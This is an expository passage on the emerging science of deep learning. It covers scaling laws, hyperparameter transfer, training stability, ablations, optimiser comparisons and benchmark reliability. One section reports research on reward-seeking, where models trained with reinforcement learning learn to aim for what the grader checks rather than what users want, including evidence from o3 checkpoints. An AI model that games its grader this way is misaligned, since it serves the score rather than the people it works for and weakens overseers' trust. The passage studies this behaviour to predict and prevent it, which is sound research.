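A neural network with 1.6 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take about 2 to the power of 51 million forms. With 50,000 examples, the same formula gives roughly 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this result guarantees nothing about the network's error.

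Theorists hoped to save such guarantees with a better measure of what a network can learn. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed why that would be difficult in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained a network of about the size just described. The network learned every random label, but it could only guess on new photographs because the labels had no connection to the pictures. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified between 86% and 89% of new photographs correctly, depending on which of the usual aids to generalisation the researchers used.

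The network could have learned the same rules in both cases. A guarantee based only on that range of rules must therefore cover the useless network as well as the good one, which makes it too weak to be useful for either. The difference between them must come from the data and the path that training takes. Some later guarantees use this information. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) examined the weights that training had found in a small network for sorting handwritten digits into two groups, and proved that a randomised version of it would misclassify at most about 16% of new digits. Its measured error was about 3%. The 16% bound is much better than 1,900%, but a buyer would learn more from an ordinary test set.

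According to Simon and colleagues, failures like these led researchers to shift from mostly studying what is mathematically possible to studying networks as physicists study gases, by measuring them first and then looking for regularities to explain.

### Forecasting the loss

The most useful regularity is that, within one family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law when developers add weights, training data or computation. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed.

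Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

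DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the penalty for size is 0.08 and the penalty for data is 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

A formula like this helps a team decide how to spend its computing budget, because the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion tokens of training text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, took about as much computation to train, and beat Gopher on most benchmarks. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss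 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

The Chinchilla formula also had a mistake in it. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues checked the fit using points recovered from a graph in the Chinchilla paper, because DeepMind had not released the data. The published constants fitted those points badly, and the published margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers later traced the problem to their fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best answer.

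With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37), Chinchilla's predicted loss rises only from 1.94 to 1.97, but the best model size and amount of training data change much more. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, the published constants give an optimum of about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens. The corrected ones give about 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very nearly the model DeepMind built. The error did little damage at DeepMind because the team's two other estimation methods had given sound results, but anyone who relied on the formula alone would have trained a network of the wrong size. Although the formula is one of the best known in the field, outsiders took two years to publish a correction, and they could do so only because the original paper gave specific numbers.

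Candidate explanations for the exponents in scaling laws point to the structure of the data, but Simon and colleagues say that no framework yet reliably predicts them from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. A team that changes the data or the architecture therefore has to train a new series of small models and fit the curve again. Nguyen sees this as typical of deep learning, where predictions mostly work within closely related settings. A scaling law for one kind of network may not hold for another, unlike the law of gravity, which applies to both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

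### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

A team can use a scaling law to choose the size of its network, but not the learning rate. The best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and few teams have the resources to try twenty rates on a network that takes months to train.

The rate changes because of how sums grow. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n incoming numbers, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the total grows only as √n. With 10,000 contributions of about size 1, the total is around 100. Designers therefore scale the starting weights by 1/√n to keep the total steady.

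Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights so that their effects on the output add up instead of cancelling, and the combined effect grows in proportion to n. If the network is 100 times wider and the step for each weight stays the same, one step changes a neuron's output 100 times as much. A learning rate that worked for the narrow network may therefore make training fail in the wide one.

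Simon and colleagues report that theorists first studied networks of infinite width and found that, under the usual scaling, the weights and internal activity hardly changed during training. These tiny changes added up to a new output, but the network learned no new features of the data. Theorists call such networks "lazy". They later found that scaling the final layer by 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the width, makes the inner layers change enough to learn features. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this idea to every layer. It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's activity by a noticeable amount that does not depend on the width. The best overall learning rate then stays roughly the same as the network widens.

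In *Tensor Programs V*, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether hyperparameters tuned on a small model also work for a larger one. They tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used the same hyperparameters to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. In another test, they tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its hyperparameters for one with 350 million, again beating the published results for the larger model. That tuning took about as much compute as training the larger model once.

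Aircraft designers do something similar when they test a scale model in a wind tunnel. They know which combinations of size, speed and air density produce the same flow, so measurements on the model also apply to the full-size aircraft. Simon and colleagues make a similar comparison with the Reynolds number, a single quantity that engineers use to predict whether fluid in a pipe will flow smoothly or turbulently, even though nobody can calculate the path of each swirl.

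Theorists have worked out a few other settings in this way. If a team doubles the number of examples in each step, it can usually double the learning rate and take half as many steps, and the network will follow nearly the same path. For optimisers like Adam, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the number of examples. Theorists also know two ways to scale a network as they add layers, but these lead to different kinds of solution, and it is not yet clear which matters more in practice. Still, μP addresses part of Rahimi and Recht's complaint, because a developer who uses it can give a better reason for choosing a learning rate than that it worked.

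### The stability limit

Theory also says how large a learning rate can be before training becomes unstable, at least in a simple case. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along one direction looks like a parabola:

L(w) = ½λw²

Here λ is the curvature, and the slope at w is λw. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore takes w to w − ηλw, or (1 − ηλ)w. The weight approaches the bottom only if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be less than 2/η. If λ is larger, every step overshoots by more than the one before. The one-weight network at the start of this reference had a curvature of 8, so its learning rate had to stay below 2/8, or 0.25.

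A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest its sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several kinds of network on photographs, using all the training data at every step. Whatever the learning rate, the sharpness climbed until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. At a learning rate of 0.02, for example, it would settle near 100. The parabola calculation implies that training should then blow up, but the loss kept falling, if unevenly.

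This happens because a real valley, unlike a parabola, is wider in some places than in others. As the weights swing back and forth across a narrow stretch, the swings push them towards a wider one. The sharpness drops, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to climb again. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out this mechanism mathematically, and Cohen and colleagues later separated the motion into a smooth average path and oscillations around it. Simon and colleagues report that the predicted paths closely match experiments on realistic networks.

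The learning rate therefore affects both the speed of training and how sharp a solution the network can settle into. This limit on sharpness is precise, though nobody designed networks to have it. So far, theorists can explain quantitatively why sharpness rises only in simplified networks. The 2/η result also holds most closely when every step uses all the data. Practitioners normally use small random batches, for which sharpness tends to settle lower. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, still call the stability of training "poorly understood" and warn that a small disturbance can cause a sudden collapse from which training does not recover.

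### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that results like these belong to a single emerging science, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as mechanics describes how forces move a body through space. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and the separate study of mechanisms inside trained models to biology.

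They offer five lines of evidence. The first is a set of simple laws that researchers discover by measurement, including scaling laws and the edge of stability. The second is that people can disentangle hyperparameters from the rest of training, as μP and the rules for batch size show. The third is that some limits, such as infinite width, simplify the mathematics. The fourth is universality, the finding that networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations. The fifth is a set of simplified networks that people can solve exactly, as physics students solve the hydrogen atom.

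A *deep linear network* shows what such a solution looks like. It has several layers, but each neuron merely adds up its weighted inputs, without the extra function that lets ordinary networks represent curves. Take the smallest case, with two weights a and b whose product should match a target s. If the weights start out equal and the loss is ½(s − ab)², then very small steps change the product u = ab at the rate

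du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the S-shaped curve that biologists use to model a growing population. The product stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. Components with larger targets learn faster. If u starts at 0.001, a component with target 4 gets halfway in about 1.0 units of time, and one with target 1 takes about 3.5. Under suitable starting conditions, a larger network of this kind breaks up into many such components and learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks often similarly learn simple functions before complicated ones.

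Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the solvable cases leave out much of what happens in real networks. Linearised networks do not learn features, and the solvable nonlinear ones each capture only part of what happens, with no framework to unite them. But they argue that researchers can use toy cases to learn which mechanisms to look for in realistic ones, and that edge-of-stability oscillations and learning in stages appear in both.

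Many theorists hope that a practical network is a rough, finite approximation to an infinitely large one, an idea that Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis. Physicists similarly derive the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, by imagining infinitely many molecules. Simon and colleagues don't propose to track hundreds of billions of interacting weights, another task that sceptics doubt is possible. They admit that nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely, but they say it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that people could not obtain in any other way.

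They answer the objection that practitioners have managed without theory by noting, as LeCun did, that steam engines came before thermodynamics. They add that theory already guides how companies divide their computing budgets and transfer hyperparameters. This is fair, though they concede that theory plays little part in daily deep learning practice.

Simon and colleagues deliberately give accurate predictions of average behaviour priority over guarantees about the worst case. That is a sensible way to build a theory like those in physics, but it is the more serious limitation for anyone who has to vouch for a system, because it would not help them satisfy a rule like the FAA's on single failures.

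### Why a predicted loss does not settle behaviour

An average loss can hide rare but serious mistakes. Suppose that on one token in a million, a language model gives a probability of one in a million to a word it should have been almost certain of. Each such mistake adds about 14 to the total loss. Averaged over a million tokens, that is an increase of 0.000014, far too small to notice in a loss of 1.94. But the mistake could harm a patient if the word is "penicillin" in a summary of their allergies.

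Even ordinary benchmark scores are harder to predict than the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) looked at 46 tasks where researchers had hoped to predict performance from pre-training loss. Only 39% followed the expected trend closely. On others, performance got worse as the loss fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

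One reason is that a score depends on comparisons that the loss does not measure. Imagine a multiple-choice question on which a small model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and its strongest rival 35%. The small model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 45%, which is better as far as the loss is concerned, but gives one tempting wrong answer 50%, and so gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a researcher would have to predict how probability moves among the wrong answers too, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

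Developers can sometimes forecast a model's abilities. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's success rate on a selection of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a test on which larger models had done steadily worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. If a developer has a good record of such forecasts, people could reasonably rely on its next forecast for a similar task, but they would have less reason to rely on one for a new kind of task.

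Another difficulty is that the best-tested scaling laws describe pre-training, while developers have quickly shifted much of their effort to the training that follows it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that RL on balance now uses more computation than pre-training. One recent model, Beam, spent just under four weeks in pre-training on 6,144 chips, then four weeks in RL on about 10,500 chips, making more than 100 million attempts at tasks during RL.

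Reinforcement learning also changes a model's weights in a regular way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the dominant part of this change grows in a straight line throughout training, in experiments with 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. The final change can therefore be extrapolated from early checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the model's performance on reasoning tasks. But extrapolating the weights only produces the model sooner. Nobody can read from the weights how the model will treat a customer, and the 96% figure covers only reasoning.

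### Which traits reinforcement learning favours

Some researchers are trying to predict behaviour itself by asking which habits RL makes more common. They worry most about *reward-seeking*, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get a high score and acts on that reasoning. When writing code, for example, a reward-seeking model works out what the grader will check and aims for that. It may earn the same training score as a model that has simply learned to write good code, but the two may behave differently later, when nobody is grading or when the grader rewards something the model's users don't want.

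The basic idea resembles natural selection. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader, and let g be the average advantage in score that such attempts have over the rest. In the simplest model of selection, which biologists call replicator dynamics,

dp/dt = g p(1 − p)

With an advantage of 0.1, a habit that starts in one attempt in 1,000 reaches half of all attempts after about 69 units of training. A habit that starts a thousand times rarer, in one attempt in a million, takes only twice as long, about 138 units. A habit's rarity before RL is therefore weak evidence that it will stay rare.

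The blog post *Physics of RL* builds on equations much like this one. It adds the possibility that the model gets better at each way of working as it practises. Reward-seeking can then win because it scores better at the start, or because the model improves at it so quickly that it overtakes the alternative. The post also allows learning to transfer between tasks, which leads to its main hypothesis.

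Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, and practice at reasoning about the grader on one task strengthens that habit on each of the others by 5% as much. For any one task, the push towards the habit is then about six times as strong as it would be from that task alone, while a trick that works on only one task gets no such help. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about the grader helps on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills do. In the post's simulations, enough variety let reward-seeking take over even when it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more variety it needed, and the boundary between runs where it took over and runs where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

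If this is right, it is awkward for developers, who vary training tasks so that models will cope with new situations. Lambert puts the number of RL environments at around a million.

The post acknowledges two simplifying assumptions. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, and it assumes that getting better at doing a task directly does not help a model that also thinks about its grader. The second assumption is probably false. One commenter objected that the equations leave out what it takes to learn a skill. If reward-seeking only works when the model is also skilled at each task, the model might do better to develop that skill further. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so a variety of tasks may favour general skills of any kind, including the ones developers want.

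The result of RL also depends on what the model was like beforehand. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which RL amplifies what a model already tends to do. If that is right, predicting the result of RL also requires measuring the tendencies the model acquired in earlier training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some evidence from a full-sized system. It examined four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later checkpoints more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. This fits the idea that RL drives reward-seeking, since attending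 to the grader increases reward under almost any scoring rule. The evidence comes from only one run of one model, and it confirms the direction of the change but doesn't test a prediction of its size.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, attempts to supply the sizes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework that describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it in experiments on several RL set-ups. Like the toy model, the framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, even when total computation stays the same. This is because dividing a fixed budget among more tasks gives each local trick less practice, while a general strategy can benefit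 from all the training.

With reliable measurements of this kind, a developer could predict which bad habits would grow during a long training run and change the tasks or the grader before starting it. Such a prediction would be much closer to an engineer's load calculation than a forecast of the loss is, and a court could compare it with what the developer did. But the measurements are hard to make. *Physics of RL* considers it hopeless to test its assumptions on existing commercial runs, where too many things change together. It proposes starting with small language models in which researchers can set the advantage of reward-seeking, training them on one task and then on many, and checking whether reward-seeking spreads at the predicted rate.

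## Controlled experiments and benchmark tests

When theory can't predict how a network will turn out, researchers have to train it to find out. They can learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time or by giving many networks the same test. Rahimi and Recht complained in 2017 that researchers in the field ran too few controlled experiments and cared too much about test scores. Since then, researchers have run some very good experiments and worked out more precisely how far people can rely on a test score.

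### Why batch normalisation works

Designers add a step called batch normalisation between the layers of a network to make training easier. For each neuron, the step subtracts the average of its values across the current batch of training examples, then divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron produces 2, 4 and 9 for a batch of three photographs, these values become about −1.0, −0.3 and 1.4. Two adjustable numbers then let the network rescale and shift the results if that helps.

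In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced a method that let them match the best image classifier of the time in 7% of the training steps. They explained the speedup by arguing that every training step changes the early layers, and so changes the range of numbers that the later layers receive, which means the later layers have to keep adjusting. They called this internal covariate shift and designed batch normalisation to reduce it.

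Most researchers accepted the explanation, though Rahimi complained in the 2017 speech that nobody had produced evidence for it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained one network without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch normalisation step. They kept changing the average and spread of the noise, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the network without batch normalisation. If Ioffe and Szegedy were right, the noisy network should have trained badly. It trained almost as well as the one without noise, and much better than the plain network. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

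Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second definition of the shift, in case the average and spread of a neuron's values were the wrong things to measure. This definition was based on how much an update to the earlier layers changes the gradient for a later one. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. In a 25-layer linear network, the plain version had almost no shift, while with batch normalisation the gradients before and after an update were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

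Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so if the slope changes abruptly nearby, a long step can increase the loss. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along a step with batch normalisation, which made longer steps safe. Some other ways of rescaling a neuron's values worked about as well and also made the loss smoother, even though they gave later layers less stable inputs than in the plain network.

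There is evidence against this explanation too. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness also climbs to 2/η in networks with batch normalisation, at least when every step uses all the data. Networks trained this way at the same learning rate η therefore end up about equally sharp with or without batch normalisation. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) says that nobody has settled why normalisation also helps networks on new data, and proposes that it limits how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches internal covariate shift.

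Researchers have known for more than ten years that batch normalisation works. For most of that time they have had strong evidence against the original explanation, but they still don't agree on a replacement.

### What an ablation can establish

Training the same network with and without batch normalisation is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. The ablation showed that batch normalisation speeds up training in that network. It couldn't show why, so Santurkar and colleagues had to add noise to investigate the cause.

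An ablation can also misstate how much a component matters, because components overlap. Suppose a plain network gets 70% of its answers right. Adding either component A or component B raises this to 78%, and adding both raises it to 80%. Removing either one from the finished network then loses only 2 points. Judging by the two ablations, A and B are worth 4 points together, but removing both would lose 10. Testing every combination would reveal this, but ten components have 1,024 combinations.

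An ablation can exaggerate a component's importance if the hyperparameters were chosen with that component in place. Batch normalisation, for example, lets a network use higher learning rates, so a team that has it will probably choose a high one. If the team then removes batch normalisation without changing the learning rate, the network may fail to train. Batch normalisation will then look indispensable, even though a lower learning rate might have fixed most of the problem. For a fair comparison, the team has to tune the network again without the component.

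### Re-tuned baselines

Much of the research on optimisers skipped this second round of tuning. The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming that these train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Developers could save enormous sums if that were true, but few switched.

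Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many comparisons of new optimisers with AdamW had run AdamW with settings borrowed from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A researcher who tuned a new optimiser but not AdamW could therefore report a twofold speedup for a method with no advantage.

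Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives and tuned all of them. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. This took too much compute for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion weights, so they predicted the best settings for those from the smaller ones. They measured speed by how much more training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size the advantage no longer showed up on ordinary benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the fastest alternatives, averaged 66.98%.

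The inventors of Soap, an alternative to AdamW, tuned AdamW separately for their own comparison. They claimed a speed-up of 1.4, closer than almost anyone else to what Wen and colleagues measured. Careful comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the results differ largely because Semenov's team used much smaller batches.

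In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) used a single graphics chip to test the claim that the Muon optimizer works better if weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the new version used a third less computation (a speed-up of 1.52). After Xin tuned both, the speed-up was 1.03. The shared setting had too much weight decay for either version, which hurt the ordinary one more. Xin also recorded three predictions in advance about how the best settings would differ. The result of one test matched none of them, and Xin reported this as an open question.

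The advantage that remained after tuning grew with the size of the model. This trend may not continue, because it rests on three sizes and Xin's largest model used only 15 million weights at a time, but it is a reason not to treat a small effect in a small model as negligible. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, also found that Muon's shrinking advantage was not inevitable. Earlier theory had suggested that weight decay matters mainly because it controls how fast the weights change direction. They built an optimiser that controls this directly, and it kept a speed-up of 20–30% at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. They also report a gain on an 8-billion-weight model, but they chose the settings for both sides of that comparison by hand, a practice the 2025 study had warned about.

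Whether Muon or AdamW is the better optimizer depends partly on whether a team wants to save data or time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons in which both trained on the same data. On training time, however, Muon was ahead only on image models. AdamW was ahead on language models because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. AdamW was also the safer choice for a team that could try only one randomly chosen group of settings.

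Rahimi and Recht asked for controlled experiments of this sort, which have corrected some widely repeated claims. The experiments get harder to run as models grow, because it is impractical to tune ten optimisers on a model that takes months to train.

### Held-out tests and what reuse does to them

According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), the field's "one simple trick" is to keep a test set separate from the training data. Builders may do whatever they like with the training set, and their models are ranked by their scores on the test set.

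Benchmark tests spread because the US defence research agency DARPA had trouble judging whether the research it funded was achieving anything. Ambitious projects had fallen far short of their goals. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in the late 1980s DARPA began to set specific tasks, share the data, and score every team on examples it had held back. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) thinks that shared data, shared code and open competitions like these explain the field's rapid progress better than deep learning does. A researcher can now rerun and modify another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

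A held-out test is reliable the first time it is used. After that, people see the scores, change their systems and try again, so they gradually start training on the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions and 1,000 people answer by flipping coins. The best of them will score about 55%. Someone who submits all 1,000 sets of guesses, reverses every set that scored below half, and then takes a majority vote on each question would score about 79% on this test and 50% on any other. A field does a milder version of this unintentionally when its researchers keep whatever raises the score.

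The best-known check on the damage from reusing test data involved ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, and researchers kept testing models on the same photographs for years. Recht and three colleagues collected new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and tested existing models on them. According to Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

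If reuse of the old test had been the main cause of the fall, the models whose builders had worked hardest on it should have dropped furthest, and the ranking should have changed. Koyejo describes the new photographs as a somewhat harder sample of the same task. Researchers had still been picking the better models, but a customer who had planned for 20 mistakes in every 100 photographs would have got between 31 and 34.

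### Guiding development and certifying a product

Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses the ImageNet result to explain why arguments about benchmarks don't get resolved. A developer who wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's needs a benchmark only to rank the two correctly. Koyejo calls this using the benchmark as a compass. A hospital or a regulator needs to know whether the system is good enough, so the score itself must also be accurate, and the benchmark has to serve as a certificate. Koyejo thinks researchers are right to defend benchmarks as compasses and critics are right to attack them as certificates.

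The two uses also differ in who suffers from a mistake. A developer misled by a benchmark wastes a round of training. If a product is wrongly certified on the basis of a benchmark, users bear the consequences, though they had no say in how it was measured. A company buying software can at least run a trial before committing. A regulator often has to decide before the product is in use, and the companies it regulates will try to raise whatever score is written into the rule.

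Koyejo does not claim that the ranking of models always stays the same. It will change if one company trains its models on questions like those in the benchmark and another doesn't, even though nobody has cheated. Certificates exist for aircraft and medical devices, but Koyejo says people mostly don't know how to build one for a system that can be used for almost anything.

### What a score measures

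Psychologists have long had to show that an intelligence test measures intelligence and not, say, familiarity with puzzles. A test that measures what it is meant to measure has what they call construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to machine learning and argue that a benchmark score measures only how well a model does on one set of examples under one scoring rule. To conclude anything more, people need further assumptions, which they should state and support with evidence.

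The assumptions needed to interpret a benchmark score depend on the conclusion being drawn from it. WeatherBench, for example, scores global weather forecasts. A researcher can use it to compare methods, but Freiesleben and Zezulka say that policymakers should choose a forecasting model by its score only if the score reflects the consequences of their decisions. A model with a low average error could still predict hurricanes poorly, and those predictions would matter far more to an emergency planner than the average error.

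Low benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did poorly. Some wondered whether such events are unpredictable, but the sample might have been too small, or the data might have left out the most important factors.

Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions written by experts. The official answers to 16 of the 99 were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that matched the key on every question would have gotten those 16 wrong.

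Developers also choose which scores to publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by just one company each, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Companies also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about their model. Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement. A benchmark that only one company reports is of little use to a customer, even as a rough guide.

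Recht now describes the field differently than he did in 2017. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a summary of a talk published in March, he writes that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation". He presents this as a description rather than a complaint, and praises the field for being honest about how much competition drives it. He argues that nobody can prove that a function learned from examples will work on new ones, so researchers persuade each other with shared data and scores. He defines evaluation as measuring the difference between what people said they expected a system to do and what it does.

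That definition would suit an engineer, since a specification is a statement of what people expect. But Recht thinks expectations for chatbots and coding agents have become too vague for it to apply. He expects people to judge these products by whether they keep paying for them, rather than by any ranking. That may be good enough for software that helps someone write emails, but a patient whose doctor relied on a bad summary had no chance to choose a different product.

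### How many tests a rare failure needs

If people agree on what counts as a failure, a developer can use the 3/n rule from the collapsed-lung example to show that failures are rare. After n independent trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. At one minute per image, a radiologist would need 500 hours to check 30,000 X-rays. Even at a rate of 1 failure in 10,000, a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

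The rule also depends on conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for any held-out test. The developer must not have used the test examples to build the system, and the examples must be independent samples of the cases the system will be used on. In practice the second condition often fails. A hospital might test a network on 30,000 X-rays, 300 of them from a portable bedside scanner, and find no mistakes. It then has plenty of evidence about ordinary X-rays but only 300 clean trials for bedside ones, so the failure rate on those could be as high as 1%. While bedside X-rays make up 1% of the total, they could add only about 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. If the hospital later takes half its X-rays at the bedside, the same network's overall failure rate could be 1 in 200. If the hospital buys a new kind of scanner, it has no clean trials for that scanner at all.

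The test examples can just as easily fail to be independent. If the 30,000 images came from only 300 patients, and the network tends to fail on particular patients, the hospital has closer to 300 independent trials. If developers find a failure, retrain the model to remove it and rerun the old test, they have used the test examples to build the system. An update also produces a different model, and the old count doesn't strictly apply to it. A low average failure rate is little protection against people who want to make a system misbehave, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

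### Easy questions, asked more than once

Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a question right on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can get easy questions right every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants, such as the same puzzle with different names or objects.

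Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. On this strict measure, a single mistake in a group's 24 attempts cuts the score from 100% to 33%, because four of the six attempts at that question, picked at random, have only a one-in-three chance of all being correct.

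The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Differences between models were also larger on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%.

If mistakes had occurred at random across attempts, the scores would have been even lower, at about 70% and 23%. The actual scores were higher because mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

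It was hard to predict which questions the models would get wrong. When one of the better models made mistakes in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one question and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. In one group about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 mistakes and the other three for 11 in total, although people who checked the group had found the same logic in all four. These results give some support to Boiten's complaint that a test on one photograph is little guide to performance on the next, even for questions that people regard as nearly identical.

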